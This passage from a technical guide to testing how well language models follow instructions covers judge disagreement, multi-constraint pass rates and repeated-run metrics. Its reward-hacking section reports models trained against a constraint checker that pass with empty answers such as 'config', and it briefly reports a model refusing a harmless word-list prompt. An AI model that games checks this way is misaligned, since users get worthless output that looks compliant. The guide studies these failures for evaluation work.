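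For the best models, wrong rejections are a bigger concern than wrong acceptances, because most of the responses being checked are correct. GPT-5 failed 22 of the 541 corrected IFEval prompts. If the checker had wrongly rejected 1% of the correct responses, about five of those 22 failures would have been correct responses.

The effect of a checking error depends on whether it occurs independently on each run. A faulty prompt, such as the one with the reversed settings, fails on all ten runs. If 1% of prompts are faulty and the model is otherwise perfect, it scores 99% on both the average and the ten-run measure, so the error doesn't compound. Such prompts are also easy to find, because every model fails them every time. An error triggered by something in the response, such as a word in bold, is more troublesome because it occurs on only some runs, as an unreliable model's failures would.

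The pass rate does not distinguish the model's errors from the checker's, so someone has to read the failures. A strong model may have only a few dozen. Reading a sample of the passes is also worthwhile, since the checker may have missed some failures.

### Comparing three judges

For constraints on meaning, the checker is a language model, and its errors are harder to find because there is no code to inspect. Xu and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge affects scores on ComplexIF, their test of several instructions over a conversation. They had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B grade the same saved responses from 14 models, so any difference in the scores came from the judges. Each judge received the conversation and the final response, and answered all the judged yes-or-no questions for that task together.

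A model's score differed by an average of 7.1 points, and by as much as 8.7, between its most lenient and strictest judges. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient judge for 12 of the 14 models, and GPT-5.5 was the strictest for 13. These differences are larger than many gaps between models. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 1.8 points higher than Sonnet 4.5 when averaged over the judges.

The ranking of the models was much more stable. The rank correlation between any two judges was at least 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order. GPT-OSS 120B also showed no clear sign of favouring its own responses. It scored them 2.8 points higher than the other two judges did on average, but it also scored other weak models higher and the strongest ones lower.

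Agreement on single questions looks high at first. Any two judges reached the same verdict on 94 to 96% of the items in the rubrics. However, about 90% of judged items passed whichever model was judging, so two judges that said yes nearly every time would agree often without reading carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Zhang and colleagues, who use it to compare a checker's verdicts with a benchmark's official ones, give the formula as:

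κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one answers yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

For example, suppose two judges each pass 92% of items and agree on 94%. By chance, both would pass 0.92 × 0.92 = 84.64% of items and both would fail 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64%, so the expected chance agreement, p_e, is 85.28%. The judges' actual agreement is 8.72 points higher, out of a possible 14.72, which gives a kappa of about 0.59.

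The study's kappas were between 0.53 and 0.64, which Xu and colleagues describe as moderate. They calculated kappa only on the items that went to a judge, while the agreement figure of 94 to 96% also includes items that a program decided, on which the judges could not differ. Without those items, raw agreement was 92.7 to 94.5%, so even the closest pair of judges disagreed on about one judged item in 18.

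Xu and colleagues suggest that the disagreements average out over thousands of items, which would explain the stable ranking. This averaging doesn't protect a reliability test, because the result for a prompt can depend on one verdict.

The study compared different judges but did not measure how often one judge changes its verdict. A tester who uses a single judge throughout can measure this by having it grade the same saved responses several times. Any variation in these grades comes from the judge, and the tester should expect at least that much noise in the model's results.

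Using the model under test as its own judge would add another complication. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models write something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. Consistency between the writing and the judgement varied widely by model and task. In one test, the models had to write a right answer with a wrong reason and later assess it. After correction for chance, GPT-4o's judgements matched its own writing perfectly, while GPT-5's matched no better than chance. Consistency also did not guarantee accuracy. On a set of medical cases, the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes that doctors had identified.

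### Passing without answering the request

Even a perfect checker tests only the constraints in its code. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found that responses from leading models sometimes pass these checks while barely answering the request.

The researchers tested current models on IFBench and scored each response twice. A program checked whether the response met the constraint, using loose scoring. Three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated from 1 to 10 how well it answered the request, leaving the constraint aside, and the researchers averaged their ratings. They also ran the requests without the constraints to see how well the models answered them.

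In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered the plain request with a full explanation and received 9.33 for quality. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its entire response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This passed the checker because it contains five numbers, but the judges gave it 2.00.

This was an extreme example of a wider pattern. All the models Yoon and colleagues compared answered the plain requests well, and all did worse once a constraint was added. The models that met the most constraints tended to give the lowest-quality answers and show the largest drops in quality. A buyer who looked only at IFBench scores might therefore choose a model that often gives poor answers. This is a practical risk because, as Yoon and colleagues note, Artificial Analysis, a widely used site for comparing models, measures instruction following only by these scores.

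Part of the drop is probably unavoidable. Many IFBench constraints, such as the ban on repeating any word in a recipe, make it hard to write a good answer. The judges also rated the responses against the plain request, so they may have marked down an odd format that the constraint required. But neither of these explains a response that consists of five digits.

### Training against a checker

One likely cause is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes several responses to a prompt, a checker scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the checker tests only the constraint, a response that meets the constraint but ignores the request scores as high as a good one. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model increases its reward without doing what its developers wanted. Pyatkin and colleagues had already observed this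 in the model they trained for IFBench.

Yoon and colleagues first compared released versions of OLMo 3, a family of open models, from before and after this stage of training. In all three pairs, the later version met more constraints but gave worse answers. The training also included other tasks, so this comparison cannot isolate the checker's effect.

They therefore ran their own experiment with Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, each with and without a reasoning stage, and with Tülu 3 8B. They trained all five on about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints, using only the checker's verdicts as the reward. On IFBench, the average share of prompts passed rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while quality fell in all five, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96.

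Answers to prompts that the model failed before training but passed afterwards were often poor, and their quality fell by an average of 2.05 points. Quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts that the model had already been passing, so training made some compliant answers worse. One prompt requested an explanation of a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times. Before training, Qwen3 1.7B met the constraint with a short, correct explanation. After training, it answered only "config", which also met the constraint.

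### How CALIF changes the reward

Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. If x is the request, c the constraint and y the response, the probability of a response given both the request and the constraint is:

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The term p(c | x) is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which response is best. Of the two remaining terms, the checker measures only the probability that the response meets the constraint. It ignores p(y | x), the probability of giving that response to the request alone. "Config" would score badly on p(y | x) because it is a very unlikely answer to a request for an explanation.

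A copy of the original model can estimate the missing term by calculating how likely each word of the response is, given the request without the constraint. Yoon and colleagues added this likelihood to the reward for Qwen3 1.7B, but this led to a different kind of reward hacking. Repetitive text is highly predictable, so the model learned to repeat itself. Its average response grew from 485 tokens (words or word fragments) to 1,677, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

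Their method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards a response when its likelihood falls within a certain range. Before training, the original model answers each prompt once with the constraint and once without it. The program then calculates how likely each answer is, given only the request. The answer written with the constraint usually has the lower likelihood and sets the bottom of the range, while the other sets the top.

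During training, a response within the range receives the checker's score plus a small bonus, as long as it meets at least one constraint. A response below the range gets the checker's score with no bonus, because it may be neglecting the request. A response above the range gets nothing, because its high likelihood may come from repetition.

Across the five training set-ups, CALIF raised the share of IFBench prompts passed from 26.98% to 34.64%, and average quality stayed about the same, at 4.59. Both ends of the range turned out to be necessary, as the results for Qwen3 1.7B show:

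| Training of Qwen3 1.7B | Prompts passed (%) | Quality (1–10) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checker only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checker plus likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the bottom limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the top limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

Yoon and colleagues also tested the models on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, which use broader criteria than IFBench. Models trained with CALIF beat the originals on 40 of 45 measures, while models trained on the checker alone did so on 14. This suggests that much of the improvement from checker-only training was specific to the checker.

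CALIF kept less than half of the gain in constraints met. Some of the lost gain was worthless, because it came from responses like "config", but the results do not show how much. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. CALIF also relies on the original model answering plain requests well, since those answers set the limits. Although CALIF needs no judge in training, the evidence that it preserves quality comes from one, GPT-5.6 Sol.

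A tester can't simply replace a judge with likelihood, because calculating likelihood requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial providers do not offer in full. Likelihood can also fail badly as a measure of quality, as the experiment with repetitive text shows.

### Scoring compliance and quality together

The obvious remedy is to count a response as successful only if it scores well on both the constraint and the answer. This would catch the five digits and "config", but it would also make the test depend on a judge again, which checkable constraints were meant to avoid. If a response needs at least 6 out of 10 for quality, a slightly stricter judge could fail many responses that had barely passed.

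Combining the checker's result and the judge's quality score into one number would make it harder to tell whether a change came from the model or the judge. It is better to report the two scores separately and name the judge. Xu and colleagues similarly recommend using programs to check constraints of form, and using judges more to rank models than to give them absolute scores.

A yes-or-no question with a low bar is probably more dependable than a rating from 1 to 10. Most judges should agree that "config" does not explain a piece of code, even if they disagree about whether a decent explanation deserves a 6 or a 7. The two questions about meaning in the sleep post already rule out some poor responses, since 400 words of nonsense would neither acknowledge the reader's worry nor suggest something to try tonight.

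The tester can use the control prompt here too, by having the same judge rate the model's responses to the plain request and the constrained one, as Yoon and colleagues did. A strict judge will probably be strict about both, so the difference between the ratings should depend less on the judge than either rating does. A large drop would mean that the model gives a worse answer when it meets the constraint.

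Judge errors still compound over repeated runs. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of good answers, a perfect model has only a 90.4% chance of passing ten runs in a row. One way to limit this is to send every rejected response to a second judge and fail it only if both reject it. This adds few judge calls when most responses pass, but it makes the test more lenient, and it helps less if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. A person can settle cases where the judges disagree.

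The tester should also save every response and its verdicts. Providers withdraw and replace the models used as judges, and without the old responses, nobody can tell whether a change in the score came from the new judge or the model under test.

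## Testing several instructions at once

The sleep post has five constraints, and a response passes only if it meets all of them. If meeting one constraint makes a model neither more nor less likely to meet another, the probability of passing is the product of the separate probabilities:

P(pass) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

Here p₁ is the probability of meeting the first constraint and k is the number of constraints. A model that meets each constraint 95% of the time will pass about 77% of prompts with five constraints, 60% with ten and 36% with twenty. Its constraint-level pass rate is 95% in every case, but its task-level rate falls because each extra constraint is another chance to fail.

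The formula assumes that the model misses each constraint independently of the others. As with the ten sleep posts earlier, the task-level rate is higher when the misses fall in the same responses, so with five constraints it could range from 75% to 95%. Even these limits assume the model still meets each constraint 95% of the time when all five are in the prompt, which a tester can't know from testing them one at a time.

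### How ComplexIF works

Xu and colleagues built ComplexIF, the test they used to compare judges, to measure how well models satisfy constraints that a user adds during a conversation. One part of the test has constraints on form, which a program checks, and the other has constraints on meaning.

For the part on form, Xu and colleagues took plain tasks from existing requests and chose one to three constraints for each from 54 of the IFBench types. A language model acting as the user planned a conversation of four to ten messages that dealt only with content, so that they could not contradict the constraints. A model then worked the constraints into these messages, always putting one in the opening request. If the model changed or dropped a number or a quoted phrase, a program discarded the task, because the instruction would no longer match the checker.

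Next, a strong model, either GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, played the assistant, and the simulated user adapted each message to the replies. The strong model wrote up to eight versions of the final response. Xu and colleagues kept the task only if at least one version met every constraint. This left 2,243 tasks, which they reduced to 1,245 to balance the constraint types and conversation lengths. The model being tested receives the earlier conversation and writes only the final response.

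In one task, the user asks for a poem in which an unquoted explanation follows every quoted phrase. Two messages later, the user adds that the last word of each sentence must become the first word of the next. In the final message, the user asks for a more timeless and elegant version without repeating either rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed both rules, but Claude Opus 4.6 failed because it ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light".

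The part on meaning has 1,471 tasks modelled on AdvancedIF prompts, with a median of six yes-or-no criteria per task. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote these tasks and was the strong model in the same eight-attempt filter.

The filter ensures that low scores don't come from impossible requests, but it also makes the scores depend on the model that did the filtering. In the part on form, almost all models scored higher on the tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved than on those GPT-5.4 had solved, by up to 12 points. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a model fails in ordinary use.

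### Scores, reasoning and conversation length

On constraints of form, the 14 models had an average task-level rate of 25.1%, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 48.4%. Individual constraints were already hard, since the models met only 37.5% of them on average. On constraints of meaning, the models met 90.6% of the criteria, but their task-level rates ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%.

Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, helped considerably. Turning it on raised the task-level rate on form from 16.0% to 28.0% for Qwen3.5 9B and from 22.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.5 27B. GPT-OSS 120B rose from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 23.1% at high effort. By comparison, going from the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 to the 27-billion version, with reasoning off, added only about 7 points. Reasoning also lengthened the Qwen models' average response from about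 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100.

These results also affect how to read the main ranking, in which the commercial models ran with reasoning on and nearly all the open models with it off. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5 27B scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 31.5%. Other settings matter too. When Xu and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning on and randomness at zero, it fell into repetition and reached its output limit on 72.9% of tasks. With the developer's recommended settings, it reached the limit on only 2.1%.

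Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps because it lets a model plan around the constraints and check them before answering. Telling a model to plan may not be enough. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, a prompt to plan first did not consistently help any of three models. Having the models check and revise their responses raised the share of prompts passed by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but had no effect on Claude Opus 4.7.

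ComplexIF showed no effect of conversation length between four and ten user messages. Each additional message changed the task-level rate by +0.53 points (standard error 0.46), which is consistent with no change. Models also met constraints from the opening message as often as more recent ones. The difficulty in these conversations was meeting several constraints together, not remembering them. However, a strong model had written the earlier replies, and in the poem task those replies followed the rules, so they may have served as examples. A model that continues from its own mistakes could do worse, and SEQUOR, a test with 50-turn conversations, found a decline.

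### Do constraints fail independently?

Xu and colleagues describe the decline in task-level rates as roughly multiplicative. The average over the 14 models was 33.4% for tasks with one constraint, 20.5% for two and 12.5% for three, so each added constraint multiplied the average by about 0.61. That fits their description, but two steps are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

A constant multiplier does not mean that the constraints failed independently. If they had, and had been as hard as those in single-constraint tasks, the multiplier would have been 0.334, and only 11% of two-constraint tasks would have passed. The table compares the actual results on form with two predictions, one based on the pass rate from single-constraint tasks and the other on the constraint-level rate from tasks with the same number of constraints.

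| Constraints per task | Constraints met | Tasks passed | Prediction from single-constraint tasks | Prediction from tasks of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.4% | 33.4% | n/a | n/a |
| 2 | 40.1% | 20.5% | 11.2% | 16.1% |
| 3 | 37.6% | 12.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |

About half of the gap for two-constraint tasks disappears when the prediction uses constraints from tasks of the same size. Models met these constraints more often, probably because they were easier. The filter would have removed hard constraints more often from longer lists. Suppose the strong model meets a hard constraint 10% of the time. If that is the task's only constraint, the model has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, which is enough to keep the task. If the task also includes a constraint that the model meets half the time, the chance of meeting both is only 5% per attempt, and the chance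 of keeping the task falls to 34%. Six IFBench constraint types also appear only in single-constraint tasks, because they leave no room for anything else in the response.

The rest of the gap remains when the test is done model by model. Every model did better than it would have if its failures were independent, by an average of 3.0 points with two constraints and 6.0 with three.

Differences in difficulty between constraints do not explain this, although they are large. Average pass rates range from 19.7% for constraints on sentences to 53.1% for those on format. Mixing easy and hard constraints in a task makes the actual rate lower than the prediction, not higher. For example, if a model meets one constraint 20% of the time and another 60%, and its failures are independent, it will meet both 12% of the time, whereas squaring the average of 40% predicts 16%.

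Xu and colleagues attribute the excess to clustering, meaning that some tasks make every constraint in them hard to meet. Suppose a model meets each constraint 90% of the time in half of the tasks and 10% of the time in the other half. Its average is 50%, so squaring predicts that it will pass 25% of two-constraint tasks. But it passes 81% of the easy half and 1% of the hard half, or 41% overall, even though the constraints within each task fail independently. Real tasks vary this much in difficulty. Of 1,168 tasks that nearly all of the 14 models answered, 36.0% were solved by none of the models and 3.9% were solved by all of them.

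Clustering is at least as visible in the tasks on meaning. If a model had a 90.6% chance of meeting each criterion independently, it would pass about 51% of tasks with 6.8 criteria, the average number. The models passed 64.5% on average. Part of the difference arises because tasks vary in length and models in strength, but the longest tasks also show a gap. For tasks with 15 to 20 criteria, applying the formula to each model separately predicts an average pass rate of about 9%, and the actual average was 28.3%. There were only 24 such tasks, so these figures are rough. The judges could also have caused some of the clustering, since each one graded all the judged criteria for a response together and a poor impression could have affected several verdicts.

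A more direct test is to measure whether pairs of constraints fail together. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* did this for 15 models and 36 constraint types, excluding incompatible combinations. It used φ, a correlation between two pass-or-fail results that is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The average φ was only 0.067. The highest values came from constraints that depended on the same part of the response. For example, a model that writes the wrong number of sentences may fail both a sentence count and an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word.

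Even when failures are nearly independent, the simple formula can be inaccurate for an average across models. With eight constraints, the 15 models in that study met an average of 40.7% of constraints and passed 5.7% of prompts, but raising 40.7% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%. A likely reason is that the average combines very different models. The strongest, GPT-5.5, stayed above 50% until there were seven constraints, while 12 of the 15 were below 50% by three. A single model that passed 45% of the eight-constraint prompts would add 3 percentage points to the 15-model average.

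The study also predicts the pass rate by multiplying the pass rates for individual constraints. Models beat this prediction by 26 points at one constraint, but by only about 1 point at twelve. The individual rates were averages over prompts with any number of constraints, so they were too low for prompts with only a few. The gap at one constraint cannot be evidence that constraints help one another, because there is no second constraint to help.

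A tester should therefore measure the task-level rate with as many constraints as they care about, because predictions from single constraints can be far off. Testing every combination is impractical, but a sample may be enough. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested ten models with up to ten instructions each and fitted a curve that predicts performance from the number of instructions alone. Its error was about 10%, even for combinations not used to fit it, and about 500 samples were enough to fit it for text generation. This method should work best when new combinations resemble the ones used to fit the curve and contain no conflicting instructions.

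### Conflicts between instructions

Some instructions are harder to follow together than separately. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-5-mini received eight instructions. The model output valid JSON, used at most 50 words, included "therefore" and mentioned a year, as instructed, but it failed the other four instructions. The JSON left no place for a final "Summary:" line or an "Assumptions" heading, its first line was too long to count as a short title, and it contained a capital letter although the instructions required all lower case.

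To study such conflicts, Anand and Chattaraj wrote 24 instructions and used the 22 that a program could check. They combined these into random sets of 1 to 20 and tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mainly on requests for advice. With one instruction, each model complied about 96% of the time. With 20, the share of instructions met fell to 60.4% for Sonnet, 43.3% for Gemini and 20.0% for GPT-5-mini.

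No response could have met all 20 instructions. Anand and Chattaraj kept impossible combinations in the test because, they argued, real prompts contain them too. They identified 15 of the 231 possible pairs as logically impossible, such as "at most 50 words" with "at least 150 words". Nine of the 15 involve JSON. A set of 20 leaves out only two of the 22 instructions, so it always contains at least two separate impossible pairs, and a response can meet at most 18. A model that chooses JSON can miss many more, while one that ignores the JSON instruction would miss that one but could still meet several others. This may partly explain GPT-5-mini's low score.

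For the other 216 pairs, the researchers compared how often a model met both instructions with the product of its rates on each alone:

interaction = P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)

A negative value means that the pair was harder than the separate results would predict. Sonnet always wrote exactly five bullet points when that was the only instruction, and always included an "Assumptions" section when that was the only one. When given both instructions, it never followed both. A conflict like this is a failure of the model, since a response could follow both by making the assumptions two of the five bullets.

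Sonnet did significantly worse than predicted on 26 of the 216 pairs of instructions that can be followed together, or 12%. The exact share is uncertain because the published 95% interval, 4.6 to 11.6%, excludes 12%, and the rates listed for the strongest conflicts are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 responses per pair. Interaction scores agreed only weakly across models, with rank correlations of 0.23 to 0.28, even with the impossible pairs included.

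Anand and Chattaraj attribute the overall decline to conflicts, but their counts give this limited support. Sonnet also did significantly better than predicted on 42 pairs, and GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicts of the three models but the steepest decline on advice. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* screened out incompatible instructions, and the average constraint-level rate still fell by about 8% of its value with each added constraint. The screening rejected about 32% of random combinations of four constraints and 98% of combinations of twelve, so a tester who combines long lists at random without screening them will mostly be testing impossible requests.

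Deliberately impossible prompts are useful because they show which instruction a model breaks when it can't follow them all. The same study included 444 of them. When one constraint banned the letter "e" and another required the word "telephone", models usually included the word and never avoided the letter. These prompts also tested the checker, which correctly failed every response.

### Rewriting the instructions

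Anand and Chattaraj also tried to recover some of the lost compliance by using what they call an instruction compiler. Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives the list of instructions and rewrites it once as a numbered checklist. It groups related instructions, merges overlapping ones and, where two conflict, notes which takes priority. An operator can then reuse the rewritten prompt for every request.

The rewriting raised the share of instructions met by an average of 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini, across sets of 8 to 20 instructions. Sonnet's share fell by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. Adding text without restructuring the list, or only changing its order, gave GPT-5-mini almost no benefit, so the improvement seems to come from the rewriting itself. In a further test of nine models from three companies with 20 instructions, weaker models generally gained more, but the researchers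 ran it only once.

The gain was smaller than Anand and Chattaraj had predicted, and GPT-5-mini still missed about two-thirds of the instructions in the largest sets. Some of the improvement may have come from the priority notes. For example, a note that lets the model abandon JSON would allow it to satisfy several other instructions. The study also did not compare the rewritten prompts with ones a competent person had written.

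For the sleep post, finding conflicts before testing is more useful than having a model resolve them. The tester can prove that the request is possible by writing one response that meets all five constraints. Five constraints make ten pairs, so 16 prompts cover each constraint alone, every pair and the full set. If the model meets two constraints separately but not together, there is a conflict to investigate. If it does well on every pair but fails the full prompt, the number of constraints is the more likely cause.

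### Hundreds or thousands of instructions

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer lists, using a single type of constraint. Its test, IFScale, has a model write a business report that must include up to 500 given words. The words rarely conflict, and a program can check whether each one appears. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when the list had 500.

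*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarises the different ways the models declined as the lists grew longer. Reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a certain number of words, then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, while GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early. In short lists, a word's position made little difference. At 150 to 200 words, models missed later words noticeably more often than earlier ones, but in longer lists the errors were evenly spread again.

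Newer models do far better on this test. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated it in May 2026 in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Results for three of the original models were close to the published ones, differing by up to about 10 points at 500 words. Current models included all 500 words, so Arize extended the list. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro included just over half at 2,000.

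At these lengths, some failures had little to do with losing track of words. Claude refused some prompts, apparently because the list contained combinations such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". On the longest lists, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its entire output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and explained that the request was impractical. The results come from a company's blog post and are based on few runs, but the improvement since 2025 is too large to be noise.

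A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still omits about 50, so a user who needed every word couldn't use it. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models with 10 to 160 rules. Kutomanov reports that by 80 rules, all five almost never followed every rule, regardless of where the rules appeared in the prompt or how they were formatted.

The type of instruction also matters at least as much as the number. GPT-5.5 can include thousands of required words, but it passed fewer than half of the prompts with seven mixed constraints in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*. That study found that as the list of constraints grew, compliance with constraints on structure, such as an exact number of sentences, fell about twice as fast as compliance with constraints on words. A model needs to use a required word only once, but it has to keep track of a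 sentence count until the response ends.

Kutomanov tried to remove such differences by making every instruction equally simple. The model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules, each of which replaces one word with another. GPT-4o mini made 95% of the replacements correctly with about 37 or 38 rules, but when every word needed replacing, it could manage only 18 or 19 rules at that accuracy. The result is precise because it rests on 642,430 replacements, but it covers one older model and a task that few users would set. A test with six instructions about length, format and tone would be more informative than one with 500 keywords for a product whose prompts combine those kinds of instructions.

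## Running the same prompt many times

To find out how often a model meets all five constraints in the sleep post, the tester has to run the same prompt many times and count the successes.

### Why results vary

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

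The sum covers all possible tokens, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the next word is "sleep" with probability 0.6 or "rest" with probability 0.4. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these probabilities to 0.69 and 0.31. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most likely token. At any higher temperature, two runs can choose different words early on, and because each choice affects the ones after it, the posts can end up quite different.

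Responses can still vary at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Providers process many users' requests together, and the order of the additions can depend on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the model outputs.

In *PolicyGuard*, Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) had GPT-4.1 decide whether five confidentiality agreements complied with 95 company guidelines, and repeated every decision ten times at temperature zero. With a plain prompt, the model was right 76.1% of the time, but it was right in all ten runs on only 69.1% of the decisions. Their system has the model answer narrow true-or-false questions about the contract and leaves the final decision to fixed rules. It was right 93.4% of the time, and right in all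 ten runs on 92.1% of the decisions.

A lower temperature doesn't always mean fewer failures. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, repeatedly sent models prompts about safety and security risks, and counted a response as a failure unless a judge labeled it safe and coherent. For Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, the failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at 1. But in a later comparison of four models, the failure rates of three hardly changed between 0 and 0.8, while the rate for GPT-OSS 20B fell from about 8% to 3%. Most of that model's failures at 0 were gibberish, which made up 6.1% of its responses. Testers should therefore use the same temperature as the product.

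### pass@k and pass^k

If a model succeeds on a prompt with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in k runs (pass@k) and the chance that all k succeed (pass^k) are:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the relevant measure for someone who can check several attempts and keep a good one. Chen and colleagues used it in 2021 for Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote code a programmer could test after each attempt. Pass^k, first used in τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, is more relevant for someone who has to use every response as it comes. A related measure, reliable@k, uses reworded versions of a prompt instead of exact repeats.

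The tester doesn't know p and has to estimate both measures from c successes in n runs. One way is to consider every possible group of k runs from the n and count how many groups meet the definition. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, the estimates are:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose the model writes the sleep post ten times and succeeds nine times. There are 210 ways to choose four of the ten runs, and 126 of them leave out the failed run, so the estimate of pass^4 is 126/210, or 0.60. Every group of four contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1.

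A simpler method, called the plug-in estimate, puts the observed success rate into the definition, which gives 0.9⁴, or 0.656, for pass^4. Suppose the model's true success rate is 0.9, so 0.656 is the correct value. If the tester repeated the whole set of ten runs many times, the number of successes would vary, and the plug-in estimate would average 0.698, which is too high. The estimate from groups is unbiased, meaning that it would average the correct value, because any group of k runs has a probability of p^k of being all successes. For pass@k, the plug-in estimate is too low on average.

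Testers usually use the unbiased estimates when they average over many prompts and have more runs than k. *QuestA* (2025), a study of training models to reason, used at least 2k runs per problem to make its pass@k estimates more stable.

The unbiased estimate of pass^k becomes crude when k is close to the number of runs. When both are 20, a model that succeeds 19 times on a prompt gets the same zero as one that never succeeds. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for using the plug-in estimate of pass^20 in Thinkingbox, a test of agents on business tasks. The plug-in estimate gives 0.36 for 19 successes in 20, but it also produces higher scores than the unbiased estimate. Kimi-K3's pass^20 was 17.60% by this method, although it passed only 68 of the 507 tasks, or 13.4%, in all 20 runs. Anyone comparing pass^k figures from two sources should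 check which estimate each one used.

Both estimates assume that each run is a separate attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises applying the pass@k formula to the test cases for a single piece of code, as if each test case were a new attempt. Counting the five constraints in one sleep post as five runs would be the same mistake. In agent tests, each run also has to start from a fresh copy of the data. Otherwise, a refund the agent issued in one run could affect the next.

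### Two models that average 90%

Suppose model A succeeds on every prompt with probability 0.9. Model B always passes nine prompts out of ten and always fails the tenth. Their averages are the same, but repeated runs separate them:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass@10 | almost 100% | 90% |
| pass^10 | 35% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

If a checker can catch failures and run the prompt again, model A is the better choice, because a second or third attempt will usually succeed. Retrying doesn't help model B. Without a checker, model B is probably better, because its failures are predictable. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that retries are also expensive when a task takes an agent a long time.

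Real models differ in similar ways. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of financial auditing, ran each task eight times. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 29% and 28% of single runs, so they would look about equal on a leaderboard, but their pass^8 values were 0.00 and 0.18.

The last row of the table is a score that Rabanser and colleagues proposed for agents. For each prompt, it compares the variance of the outcomes, p(1 − p), with its largest possible value, which is 0.25 and occurs when the model succeeds half the time:

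1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

The outcome-consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all prompts. Model A scores (1.8 − 1)², or 0.64, on every prompt. Model B scores 1 on the prompts it always passes, and also 1 on those it always fails, because (0 − 1)² is 1.

A model that fails every prompt in every run would therefore get a perfect score. The score is designed to measure consistency separately from success, so it is misleading on its own. In the contract review study by Malik and colleagues, about 86.5% of the decisions should have been "compliant". A program that always gave that answer would be perfectly consistent and more accurate than GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt, but it would never find a problem in a contract. A tester should report the consistency score only alongside the pass rate.

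The score is also too high with only a few runs, because a few outcomes can look more consistent than the model is. With five runs per prompt, the number Rabanser and colleagues used, model A would average 0.71 instead of 0.64, and a model that succeeds half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0. This matters little if every model has the same number of runs, but a score from five runs is not comparable with one from 50.

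### How many runs are enough

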